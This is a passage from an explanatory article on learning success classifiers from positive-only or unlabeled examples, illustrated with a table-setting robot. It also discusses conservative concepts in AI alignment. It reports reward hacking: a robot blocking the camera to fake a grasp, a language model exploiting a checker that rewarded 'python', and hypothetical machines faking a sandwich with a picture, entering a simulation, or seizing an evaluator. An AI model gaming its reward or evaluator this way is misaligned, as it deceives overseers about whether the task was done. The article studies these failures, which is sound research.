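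| Marked photographs above the cut-off | Pool above the cut-off | Ratio | Ratio plus margin, 10 marks | Ratio plus margin, 1,000 marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 0.278 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 12.6% | 0.210 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.200 | 4.92 | 1.06 |

With 1,000 marks, the method picks the middle row and returns 0.21. With ten, it picks the top row and returns 0.278, which is 39% too high. Garg and colleagues' guarantee would not cover the ten-mark case, because it requires at least 74 held-out marks if the best group contains 10% of the good frames, as in the bottom row.

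Even with the right cut-off chosen in advance, ten marked photographs would give an imprecise estimate. If 60% of tidy tables score above the cut-off, then in about 90% of samples of ten marked photographs, between four and eight will score above it. The estimate would be 0.32 with four and 0.16 with eight. With 100 marked photographs, the corresponding range is 0.19 to 0.24.

Given enough data, the method finds α if some cut-off has only good states above it. Garg and colleagues call the states above such a cut-off a pure positive bin. If bad states are also above the cut-off, the estimate is too high. In the example with mess on the floor, no cut-off brings the ratio below 0.3.

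A classifier trained for too long memorizes the tidy frames in the pool as bad, which makes the ratios inaccurate. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues' full method, (TED)ⁿ, alternates between estimation and training. After some ordinary training, it estimates α, sets aside that share of the pool, highest scores first, and trains the classifier for one pass to separate the marked examples from the rest. It then repeats the cycle from the estimate. The initial training matters because early estimates of α are often close to 1, and using them would set aside nearly the entire pool.

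The next table shows the average error in α when half the pool was good. CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits were each split into two groups of classes, and the last row uses film reviews. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (Jain and White, 2016) introduced AlphaMax, which tries different shares and returns the largest that still fits the data as well as any other. KM2 is slower and compares the two samples using a measure of similarity between inputs.

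| Data | (TED)ⁿ | Best Bin alone | AlphaMax | Elkan and Noto | KM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two groups | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.125 | 0.192 | 0.168 |
| Dogs against cats | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.226 | 0.331 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.029 |
| Film reviews | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.070 | 0.120 | not tested |

If anything, the comparison favors the middle three methods, because Garg and colleagues used true labels to decide when to stop training those classifiers but not for (TED)ⁿ. However, (TED)ⁿ depends on a suitable network. Its error on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.225 with a simple network that was not designed for images. With the better network, it produced a classifier that was 82.7% accurate, compared with 77.2% for the non-negative estimator, which was given the true α.

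The ranking of methods also depends on the data. TIcE, Bekker and Davis's decision-tree method, searches for the part of the data with the highest rate of marks, since that rate can't exceed c. TIcE and KM2 were the most accurate methods in a small comparison on 11 data sets that Bekker and Davis describe, but TIcE's errors on Garg and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 tasks were 0.251 and 0.286.

### What a hundred marks can do

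Experiments with fewer marks are less encouraging. Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, tested AlphaMax on eight larger data sets with 1,000 marked examples each and four smaller ones with 100 each. Its average error was 0.03 on the larger sets and 0.09 on the smaller ones. The data sets also differed in difficulty, so the number of marks may not explain the whole gap. In one of the smaller sets, which contained diabetes records, the true share was 0.251. AlphaMax was off by 0.120 on average, and Elkan and Noto's method by 0.351. Since a share can't be negative, an average error of 0.351 means that Elkan and Noto's method usually guessed far too high.

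Jain and colleagues also studied wrong marks. If a tenth of the marked photographs actually show untidy tables, a method that treats them all as correct will produce an estimate of the share of tidy tables that tends toward 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 instead of 0.2, even with unlimited data. When a quarter of the marks in a spam data set were wrong, AlphaMax's error rose from 0.046 to 0.155. A version that also estimates the share of wrong marks had an error of 0.044.

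### Regrouping the lookalikes

Yao and colleagues tried to reduce the error that arises when irreducibility fails. Their method, called regrouping, trains a classifier to separate the marked sample from the pool, then adds a copy of the tenth of the pool that most resembles the marked sample to that sample. They then run an ordinary estimator on the enlarged sample.

The theory behind it describes an ideal version that would move only the bad states in some small region to the good side. That region would then contain no bad states, so it would serve as an anchor set. The new estimate would be α + (1 − α) · g, where g is the share of bad states moved. Moving 1% of the untidy frames would give 0.208 instead of 0.3.

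But nobody can pick out those bad states. The practical version uses only the marked sample and the pool, so it must give the same answer whenever those two are the same. For the pool with 300 tidy-looking frames, if the marked sample is as large as the pool, as in Yao and colleagues' experiments, and there is enough data to remove sampling error, the method returns about 0.25. That is better than 0.3 if 100 of those frames conceal a mess, but worse if all 300 tables really are tidy, because then 0.3 was correct.

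In practice, regrouping helped more often than it hurt. Across nine real data sets and samples of 800 to 3,200, it reduced the average error of all five estimators that Yao and colleagues tried. AlphaMax's average error fell from 0.116 to 0.100, and KM2's from 0.117 to 0.111. But on one data set, with samples of 800, KM2's error rose from 0.035 to 0.065. Regrouping also needs a reasonably large marked sample. With ten photographs and 1,000 frames, it would add 100 copied frames to the ten photographs, and the estimate for the pool above would fall to about 0.11.

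*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) gives a less demanding condition that still determines α, and a way to resample the data so that existing estimators can use it. The resulting estimates were better than those from regrouping. The programmer still has to assume that the condition holds.

### Getting α from somewhere else

It may be easier to estimate α by asking a person to judge frames drawn at random from the pool. If they find 10 of 50 tidy, the exact 95% interval for α is 10% to 34%. That is wide, but it doesn't depend on irreducibility or SCAR, and a person standing in the room can see the floor. The programmer can also use the 40 confirmed untidy frames for training. Bekker and Davis suggest earlier studies and knowledge of the field as other sources for α.

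Some people will mark only some of the good cases, even when asked. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) gives an algorithm for this situation. It requests labels on a random sample and keeps every candidate rule that accepts all the cases marked good. It then discards the rules that fit the data poorly and requests labels on new cases that all the remaining rules accept. These cases should all be good, so the share marked good estimates c.

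Many papers take α as given. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) does so, and refers readers who don't know α to estimators published between 2015 and 2021. VPU, the method of Chen and colleagues, does not use α. It trains the classifier so that weighting the pool by the classifier's scores reproduces the distribution of marked examples. But the method assumes an anchor set and scales the scores so that the highest is 1, so it will score tidy-looking frames as certainly tidy even if a third of them hide a mess.

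### When people mark only the clearest cases

Every method so far, except asking a person directly, assumes SCAR. Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, consider this assumption unrealistic in many applications because people choose which outcomes to mark.

Suppose 100 of the 200 tidy frames show immaculate tables and the other 100 are borderline, perhaps with a cup slightly out of line, and the person marks only immaculate tables. The marked frames then represent only the immaculate half of the good frames, and that half is 10% of the pool. Without lookalikes, a perfect estimator with unlimited data would put the share of good frames at 0.1 and count the borderline tables as bad.

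Knowing the true α would not help the programmer recover the borderline frames, because the marks do not distinguish a borderline table from a messy one. Under the formula with the floor, the estimated risk is zero for a classifier that accepts only the immaculate frames, for one that also accepts the 100 borderline frames, and for one that adds 100 frames of scattered cutlery instead.

The situation is better if people mark borderline cases occasionally. Bekker and Davis describe this with a propensity score e(x), the probability that a person marks state x if it is good. Researchers call such marking instance-dependent. Under SCAR, e(x) is the same for every good state. In general,

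P(marked | x) = e(x) · P(good | x).

If the propensity e(x) is known, the programmer can weight each mark by 1/e(x). Suppose the person marks 8 of the 100 immaculate tables and 2 of the 100 borderline ones. Each marked immaculate photograph then counts 12.5 times and each marked borderline one 50 times, so each group has a total weight of 100. Half of what the classifier learns about tidy tables now depends on two photographs. If the person never marks borderline tables, their propensity is zero and the correction is impossible.

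Without the weights, an estimator again gets α wrong. The marks are 80% immaculate, but immaculate tables make up only 10% of the pool, so α appears to be at most 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. Chen and colleagues observed the same effect with 3,000 marked pictures of clothing. The good class consisted of trousers, coats and sneakers in equal numbers, and the true α was 0.3. When they marked all three equally often, KM2 returned 0.267. When they marked ten times as many trousers as coats or sneakers, it returned 0.144. The non-negative estimator classified poorly with these estimates. It classified well despite the bias when given the true α, though even in the most biased case coats and sneakers had about 250 marks each.

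### When the ranking survives

If people mark clear cases more often than doubtful ones, the scores still rank outcomes in the right order (see the previous section), but the cut-off for calling an outcome good may be wrong.

For example, suppose an immaculate frame is 95% likely to be tidy, and the person marks 8% of such frames when they are tidy. A borderline frame is 60% likely to be tidy, and the person marks 2% of those that are. The probabilities of a mark are then 7.6% and 1.2%, which rank the two frames correctly. If the person marks 5% of tidy tables overall, Elkan and Noto's corrected cut-off is half of that, or 2.5%, so the classifier rejects the borderline frame even though it is more likely tidy than not.

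Kato and colleagues therefore first learn a score that preserves the order of the true probabilities, then set a threshold on it. If α is known to be 0.2, for instance, the programmer can accept the 200 highest-ranked frames in the pool. Their method did better than earlier PU methods on several real data sets. But it can't rank good cases that people never mark above scattered cutlery, because both have zero probability of being marked.

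Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how much biased marking can increase VPU's error, given an anchor set and unlimited data. If the marked outcomes were 52% immaculate and 48% borderline, but the true split was even, the extra error would be at most about 8 percentage points. If the marked outcomes were instead split 80% to 20%, the limit would exceed 100 points and so be uninformative.

### Which way each error pushes

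A wrong α distorts Elkan and Noto's correction in the same direction as the risk formula. Too high a value admits bad states, and too low a value rejects good ones. With ten marks and a pool of 1,000 frames, assuming an α of 0.3 gives a c of 10/310, about 0.032, when the true value is 0.048. Dividing by the smaller number inflates every score by 48%, so a frame with a 35% chance of being tidy scores 0.52 and passes, and the robot may stop while the table is still a mess. Assuming an α of 0.1 gives a c of 0.091, so a frame with a 90% chance of being tidy scores 0.47 and fails, and the robot may go on rearranging a table that was already fine.

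The table shows what happens in a pool with 200 tidy frames if the estimator and classifier make no other mistakes. In the last row, the frames with hidden mess look like immaculate tables.

| Problem with the data | Estimated α | Untidy frames accepted | Tidy frames rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 untidy frames look tidy | 0.3 | 100 | 0 |
| The person never marks the 100 borderline frames | 0.1 | 0 | 100 |
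| Both | 0.2 | 100 | 100 |

When both problems occur, the two errors in the estimate of α cancel exactly. The classifier still misclassifies 200 of the 1,000 frames, which is no better than rejecting them all.

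## Drawing the boundary close to the examples

The methods described so far estimate the boundary between good and bad outcomes, and a wrong α or a biased set of marks misplaces it. A more cautious learner accepts only the states that the marked examples require it to accept. It needs neither α nor a pool, but it may reject most good outcomes.

### The tightest box

Suppose a person judges a table by two measurements, the gap between the fork and the plate and the angle of the knife. The table is tidy if the gap is between 1 and 5 centimeters and the knife is within 10 degrees of straight. On a graph with one measurement on each axis, the tidy tables fill a rectangle. The robot is programmed to look for a rectangle but has to learn its limits. In the ten tables marked as tidy, the gaps run from 1.4 to 4.7 centimeters and the angles from −8 to 7 degrees. A tightest-fit learner accepts a table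 only if both measurements fall within those ranges.

This learner never accepts an untidy table. The true rectangle contains all ten marked tables, so it also contains the tightest rectangle around them. The argument doesn't require SCAR. If the person marks only immaculate tables, the learner's rectangle gets smaller, but it still contains no untidy tables.

The guarantee requires every mark to be correct, since a single mistaken mark with a gap of 20 centimeters would stretch the rectangle that far. It also requires the tidy tables to form a rectangle, which Kee and colleagues' two layouts, one with the knife to the right of the plate and one with it to the left, do not. If the knife's position is one of the measurements, the tightest range runs from one side of the plate to the other, so the learner also accepts a knife lying across the middle of the plate.

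### What caution costs

If the good values of a measurement are spread evenly over a range, the distance between the smallest and largest of *n* marked values covers on average (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of that range. For ten marks this is 9/11, or 82%. With *d* independent measurements, the tightest box covers on average

((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))^*d*

of the good region.

| Marks | 1 measurement | 2 measurements | 5 measurements | 20 measurements |
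|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 67% | 37% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 96% | 90% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99% | 96% |

If the pool's 200 tidy frames were spread the same way, a robot with ten marks would recognize about 134 of them using two measurements per frame, but about four using 20. Covering half of the 20-dimensional region would take 58 marks, and covering 90% would take 380.

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, uses the tightest rectangle to show how a learner's error can be bounded without assuming an even spread. The proof uses four strips, one along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, each just wide enough to hold 2.5% of the tidy tables. If every strip contains at least one mark, any tidy tables the learner misses lie within the strips, so it misses at most 10% of them. The chance that a particular strip contains none of *n* marks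 is 0.975^*n*, so about 175 marks are enough to be 95% sure that no strip is empty. A box with 20 measurements has 40 sides, so the same guarantee requires about 2,700 marks. Unlike the guarantee against false positives, these figures assume SCAR.

Low coverage is less of a problem for a robot that sets tables than for one that sorts photographs. Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, study people who respond to a classifier, such as students who work harder to reach a school's published cut-off. In their model, rejecting a qualified student doesn't count as an error if the student can reach a score that the school rightly accepts. A false positive is worse because everyone who can reach the wrongly accepted score may aim for it. Similarly, a table-setting robot needs to reach only one tidy arrangement that the classifier accepts,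 but it may aim for an untidy one if the classifier accepts that too. The 2% box might be good enough for laying a table, although the robot would also rearrange the other 196 tables that were already fine.

### Which rules can be learned from good examples alone

The tightest box is a special case of a closure. A learner starts with a class of candidate rules and discards those that reject a marked example. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term "closure" for the set of states that all the remaining rules accept. If the true rule is among the candidates, every state in the closure is good. The marked examples don't determine whether a state outside it is good.

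In some classes, including all intersection-closed classes, the closure is itself one of the candidate rules. A class is intersection-closed if the overlap of any two of its rules is also a rule in the class. For example, two rectangles overlap in a rectangle, and combining two checklists gives a longer checklist. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) describes the closure algorithm for such classes, which returns the smallest rule that contains the good examples and ignores bad ones. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proved that its error bound is the best possible for every such class, up to a constant factor.

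In 1987 the computer scientist B. K. Natarajan worked out when a learner can avoid false positives altogether. As Sharma and Sun restate the result, the class of rules must meet two conditions. First, its VC dimension, the largest number of states that the rules can divide into good and bad in every possible way, must be finite. For rectangles on a plane it is four. Second, whatever data the learner sees, there must be a least rule, which fits the data and accepts only states that every other fitting rule also accepts. Intersection-closed classes meet the second condition.

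Many simple classes of rules have no least rule. Suppose each candidate rule accepts everything on one side of a straight line across the graph. Many such rules accept all ten marked tables, and the region that all of these rules accept is a polygon with marked tables at its corners. No single line produces that polygon, so this class has no least rule.

Returning the polygon doesn't solve the problem. If the good states lie along an arc of a circle, the polygon touches the arc only at the marked points, so the learner rejects every new good state. If the learner also accepts states outside the polygon, some of them may be bad. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, conclude that almost no interesting class can be learned from good examples alone without assumptions about how the states are distributed.

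Ben-David and colleagues disproved Natarajan's conjecture that the same conditions would apply to a learner that may make a few false positives but must still return a rule from the class. Suppose every candidate rule accepts one standard table layout plus exactly one other layout, and every marked example shows the standard one. There is no least rule, and any rule the learner returns will accept a layout that nobody marked. If the learner always picks the same extra layout, that layout may turn up in half of all frames. If it picks at random from 100 rules with different extra layouts, it has only a 1% chance of accepting any particular untidy layout. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a class with finite VC dimension is learnable in this sense exactly when the learner can always spread the risk like this. Some classes can be learned only by choosing at random.

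An unlabeled pool makes many more classes learnable, and Lee and colleagues showed that the pool can be quite inaccurate. Their reference samples may come from a different source than the states on which the classifier will be used. In medicine, for instance, the confirmed cases may come from one hospital and the unlabeled records from the whole country. The requirement is that no group of states can be common in use and very rare in the pool:

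share in use ≤ (1/σ) · (share in the pool)^(1/*q*),

where σ and *q* are known constants. If half of the pool comes from the right household and half from somewhere else, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and *q* = 1.

Under this condition, every class with finite VC dimension is learnable. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed is the VC dimension divided by (εσ)^(2*q*), where ε is the allowed error. For a 10% error and the half-and-half pool, that is 400 times the VC dimension when *q* = 1 and 160,000 times when *q* = 2.

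Lee and colleagues' algorithm looks for a rule that accepts nearly all the marked examples and as few pool frames as possible. One such rule can still be far from the correct one, because the pool may contain many states that never occur in use. The algorithm therefore repeats the search on the parts of the pool where the previous rule might be unreliable, and accepts only what all the resulting rules accept. An error of 10% takes about ten repetitions. The algorithm doesn't need α, but it assumes SCAR.

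### Producing good outcomes without finding the boundary

A robot that has to lay a table may only need to produce one tidy table, without knowing which other tables are tidy. Computer scientists have studied the difference between these two tasks with examples from language.

In Mark Gold's 1967 model, an adversary picks a rule from a known list and shows the learner everything that fits it, one item at a time and in any order. The learner guesses the rule after each item and succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is right. Gold proved that for many simple lists, no learner is guaranteed to succeed.

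In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) explain the proof with sequences of whole numbers. In a simplified version, the list contains "all whole numbers", "all whole numbers from −1 up", "from −2 up" and so on. The adversary shows −1, 0, 1, 2 and onward until the learner names "from −1 up", which it must eventually do because that could be the answer. The adversary then shows −2 and continues upward until the learner names "from −2 up", and so on. Over the whole infinite sequence, the adversary shows every whole number, so the right answer is "all whole numbers", but the learner names a wrong rule infinitely often.

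With this list, the learner can easily produce new numbers that fit by picking them from the closure. After seeing 5, for example, it can answer 6, because every rule on the list that allows 5 also allows 6.

The closure isn't always enough. Suppose each rule is a regular sequence plus any finite set of exceptions, such as the positive multiples of 5 together with 7 and 12. Everything shown so far might be an exception, so the closure contains nothing new. The learner can instead take the two largest numbers seen so far and add their difference to the larger one. After seeing 7 and 12, it would answer 17, which is wrong. Once the two largest numbers are multiples of 5 above 12, such as 20 and 35, it answers 50, and all its later answers are also right.

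Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a method of this kind exists for every list of rules that can be numbered first, second, third and so on. Their method keeps a rule only if it fits the examples and lies entirely inside every earlier rule that fits. Using the first rule that fits until an example contradicts it can fail, because good examples never contradict a rule that accepts too much. With each new example, their method considers one more rule from the list, and it produces a new item from the last rule it has kept. From some point on, the true rule is always among those kept, and every rule kept after it lies inside it, so the items are valid.

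The theorem guarantees little for a robot with ten photographs. The errors will eventually stop, but the theorem doesn't specify when, and the learner can't tell when they have. The guarantee is stronger for a finite list of candidate rules, where a fixed number of different examples, which depends only on the list, is enough for the learner to start producing valid items. Still, no fixed number is enough to identify the rule. If the candidates are "all strings of letters" and "all strings of even length", even-length strings fit both, however many the learner sees.

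Ensuring validity may also reduce variety. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method may end up producing items from an ever smaller part of what is valid. For example, a learner that is supposed to produce even numbers could satisfy the theorem with powers of two alone. Of the 500,000 positive even numbers up to one million, only 19 are powers of two, and the share approaches zero as the range grows.

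*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) found that some loss of breadth is unavoidable under strict definitions of breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, used a less demanding measure, the share of valid items that the learner eventually produces. They confirmed that this share could be zero for earlier methods, and gave a method that always keeps it above zero. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) found collections of languages for which accepting a higher error rate brings no additional breadth. The central question in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) is still how much breadth a learner can guarantee for a given collection. A household that is happy with any tidy table might not mind the same layout every night, but a learner that has to recognize other people's tidy tables needs breadth.

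### Conservative concepts

All these results assume that the learner already has a list of rules that includes the true one, and nobody has such a list for tidy tables. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a less formal version of the cautious approach in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. A conservative concept is a simple rule that covers the good examples and accepts as little else as possible.

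Yudkowsky's first illustration uses numbers. A person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. Several rules fit these answers:

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

The first rule is the simplest, but it also accepts −1 and 9 to the power of 999, which are very unlike the examples. The last is the narrowest, but it only lists the examples, so an agent that followed it could not produce anything new. The middle two rules are conservative concepts, and the one about primes is slightly narrower and slightly more complicated.

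In his second illustration, a machine has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. People show it five burritos and five other objects. The simplest rule that separates them probably doesn't involve poison, because none of the ten examples is a poisoned burrito. People could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it bad, but the machine might still use ricin. If they added an example with ricin too, it might use radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, people don't have to think of every poison. The five good burritos contain none, so a narrow enough rule would exclude anything with such an unusual ingredient. The rule would still have to be broad enough to allow new burritos that differ from the first five.

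Yudkowsky applies the same idea to plans. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, rather than build a nanomachine to assemble it. If an unusual step had clear advantages, the planner could flag it for a person to check.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) discusses a system that learns from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If it learns the simplest concept of a screwdriver, it might produce extremely tiny ones, because they are cheap to make. If it learns the narrowest concept, it might report that it can't make any, because it can't reproduce a scanned example exactly. A second network used to tell new screwdrivers from the originals might likewise reject every new one because the system doesn't have the exact shade of paint.

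Taylor and colleagues suggest defining the conservative concept as the set of objects that are unambiguously positive. If an object is ambiguous whenever the rules that fit the data classify it differently, this set is the closure. How well the definition works then depends on the list of candidate rules. If no rule on the list excludes ricin, they will all classify a burrito with ricin as fine. But the closure shrinks to the original examples if the list contains every possible rule. Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether any natural concept lies between the simplest and the narrowest.

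A programmer could try to set the middle ground by training a classifier to minimize

mistakes on the examples + λ₁ · complexity of the rule + λ₂ · share of all possible states accepted.

The larger λ₂ is, the tighter the boundary. The classifier may leave out an isolated good example until people mark several others like it. The last term can be hard to measure, though the programmer can compute it exactly for a decision tree. For example, a tree that accepts 51 of the 256 possible brightness values of one pixel accepts about 20% of the possible inputs. There are far too many possible photographs to count, and the programmer learns little from testing random ones because nearly all of them look like static. The programmer could compress each photograph into a short list of numbers and test points in that smaller space, but ten test values for each of 20 numbers already make 10²⁰ combinations.

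Lee and colleagues' method avoids this problem by counting accepted frames in the pool, which takes little computation. However, the count doesn't penalize a classifier for accepting states that are missing from the pool. For example, if the pool has no frame in which the crockery has gone over the far edge of the table, a classifier can accept the bare surface without raising the count. A penalty on accepting any possible state would discourage this.

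### Poison inside the boundary

Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher commenting on the burrito proposal, distinguished two readings of the task. In the first, people hope the machine will extend "burrito" from the examples as they intended, which Christiano considered hopeless. In the second, a burrito is whatever some evaluator would accept given enough time, and people only need the machine to avoid mistakes. The evaluator must be a process they can run.

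Christiano argued that, on the second reading, nobody has to build in conservatism. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, a machine can earn high scores by learning it and making only definite burritos. Yudkowsky replied that extending the concept from samples seemed much simpler than defining an ideal evaluator, which would have to know about every poison people could detect. He also asked whether the machine might seize control of the evaluator's output or use a poison unknown to its builders. Christiano answered that the evaluator might need to be only somewhat more capable than the machine. If it checked 1% of the burritos, it could spend 50 times as much computation on each one as the machine did. He said the biggest open problem in his approach was how to make such an evaluator succeed.

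A robot with ten marked photographs and no evaluator is in the first situation, so Christiano's argument doesn't remove the need for caution. Even with an evaluator, checking one burrito in a hundred works better for correcting frequent mistakes than for preventing a single fatal one, which would have a 99% chance of going unchecked.

Another difficulty, which Yudkowsky raised himself, is that a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical in a photograph, so a narrow boundary around the images of good burritos would include both. The boundary has to enclose the things that cause the images. For the same reason, even the tightest box is not safe if the measurements leave out something that matters, since a table can have exactly the right gap and angle with mess on the floor.

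Taylor and colleagues consider how a machine might learn to put a real sandwich in a room, rather than something that only looks and weighs like one. The machine could fake this by putting a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scale. They suggest describing each state by features that help predict what the machine would observe after further actions. A picture and a sandwich would then have different descriptions, because moving the camera would reveal the paper. But the machine could connect itself to a simulation in which every later observation matches what a real sandwich would produce. So they also suggest letting the description change only slowly, so that entering the simulation can't suddenly make the state look like success. They had not worked this out formally or tested it.

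A narrow concept may also contain dangerous cases even if its boundary is right for ordinary ones. Suppose one marked burrito was very hot, another very salty, another unusually large and another several days old. The tightest box around the examples accepts a burrito with all four properties, because each is within the examples' range. A box with 20 measurements has more than a million corners, and ten examples can't show what most of them are like. If very hot, very salty burritos score highest on some other criterion, such as cost, the machine will tend to pick one of those corners. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a strong enough search might find such cases. One suggestion was to treat an object as unusual if it is the only one in the concept with some special property that the search favors, but anything the machine plans is special in at least one way, because the machine planned it. Taylor's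 quantilizers instead limit the search.

### Detecting robot failures from successes

Engineers already use detectors that learn from good examples alone, usually to raise an alarm when something looks unfamiliar. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called FAIL-Detect for robots trained to imitate human demonstrations. Failures varied even in the simple task of putting a square nut on a peg. The robot dropped the nut early or late, tilted it on the peg, or never picked it up.

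The first of FAIL-Detect's two stages trains a model on successful demonstrations to score how unfamiliar each moment is. The most consistent model that Xu and colleagues tested, logpZO, learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise that follows a bell curve. Unfamiliar observations tend to land farther from the center of the curve, and the squared distance from the center is the score. Another model, RND, learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on successful data. It tends to copy them badly on unfamiliar data, so the size of its error is the score.

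The second stage sets how high a score must be to trigger an alarm. The robot performs the task, and the researchers keep the successful runs. They use some of these runs to compute the average score at each moment, and the others to measure how far a successful run strays from that average. They then set a limit for each moment so that about 95% of successful runs stay below it from start to finish. This technique, conformal prediction, limits false alarms as long as new runs take place under the same conditions. It does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

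Xu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. In simulation, they set the limits with 97 to 989 successful runs, depending on the task and the type of robot policy. For the real robot, they had only 17 to 30 successful runs and used 12 to 23 of them to set the width of the limit. With 12 runs, even a limit set at the largest deviation seen can guarantee only that 12 out of 13 successes (92%) will pass.

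The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Guessing at random gives 50%. The best score in each test averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Those averages are optimistic for someone without failure data, because picking the best score for each task requires knowing which runs failed. The logpZO model was among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on the robot. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, fast enough to use during a task, while an earlier method took 1.45 seconds. Its alarms often came at a recognizable moment, such as when the nut slipped from the gripper.

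A detector with 74% accuracy would still raise many false alarms on a task that usually succeeds. If it caught 74% of failures and passed 74% of successes, and 10 runs in 100 failed, it would raise about 7 correct alarms and 23 false ones.

False alarms got worse under unfamiliar conditions. Xu and colleagues tested the robot on the spill task with a green towel, although the training data showed only white and gray ones. In the towel-folding task, they started with a crumpled towel and put a blue spatula beside it. With limits set under the original conditions, most scoring methods became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of those successes were slow or jerky, so an alarm was sometimes reasonable. Setting new limits from successful runs under the changed conditions improved the results, but this required collecting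 those runs first.

The detector could also measure familiarity more crudely than its designers wanted. Xu and colleagues found that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. The robot was not optimizing for a good score in these experiments, so it had no incentive to exploit this weakness.

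## Using a success classifier as a reward

Once an engineer uses a classifier's score as a robot's reward, the robot's own search determines which states the classifier has to judge.

The basic method first trains a success classifier on the marked examples and on some states that count as bad. As the robot practices, it receives a reward at each step equal to the logarithm of the success probability that the classifier gives the robot's current state, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of this reward. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang et al., 2019) calls the version with a fixed classifier the naive classifier.

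The logarithm makes small early improvements count. A score of 0.001 gives a reward of −6.9, 0.01 gives −4.6 and 0.99 gives about −0.01, so going from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the reward as much as going from 0.1 to 1. If the score climbs steadily as the table gets tidier, the robot gets useful feedback long before it finishes.

### Why an accurate classifier can be a bad reward

Suppose the robot can bring about a million different states, of which 100 are good. The classifier accepts all 100 good states and 0.1% of the bad ones, so it classifies 99.9% of all states correctly. But 0.1% of the 999,900 bad states is about 1,000, so the classifier accepts about 1,100 states in total, and only one in eleven of them is good.

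The table shows how low the false-positive rate has to be. The last column gives the number of confirmed bad states that the classifier would have to label without a mistake before an engineer could be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

| False-positive rate | Bad states accepted | Share of accepted states that are good | Bad states needed for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% | 300 |
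| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 99% | 3 million |

The tidy-table classifier from earlier accepted 8.75% of untidy frames. At that rate it would accept about 87,000 of the bad states here.

A program that sorts photographs classifies whatever it is given, and most photographs are easy to reject, but a trained robot ends up almost entirely in states that the classifier accepts. If it reached each of the 1,100 accepted states equally often, it would fail ten times out of eleven. It would probably fail more often than that, because bad states are often easier to reach. Clearing the table takes one sweep of the arm, while a proper layout requires placing four objects. Better training doesn't help, because it only makes the robot faster at finding states that score well.

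Human judges have false positives too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which a person watched a robot on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that one viewpoint.

A false positive does harm only if the agent can find it and gains enough by repeating it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the automatic checkers used to train language models, describes a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python". With this checker, the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another case, the false positive occurred only half the time, and the model did not exploit it because the advantage was too small.

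### Turning the agent's own states into bad examples

The naive classifier's false positives stay in place however often the robot exploits them. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a method called VICE that retrains the classifier as the policy changes. Each round has three steps:

1. The robot follows its current policy and records the states it reaches.
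2. The classifier learns to separate the marked examples from those states, all of which count as bad.
3. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more from the new classifier.

Suppose the robot has learned to push everything off the table because the first classifier gives the bare surface a high score. In the next round, frames of the bare table are among the bad examples, and no marked photograph resembles them, so their score falls. VICE can correct a mistake only after the robot has found it.

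VICE's classifier, or discriminator, has a special form:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a | s)).

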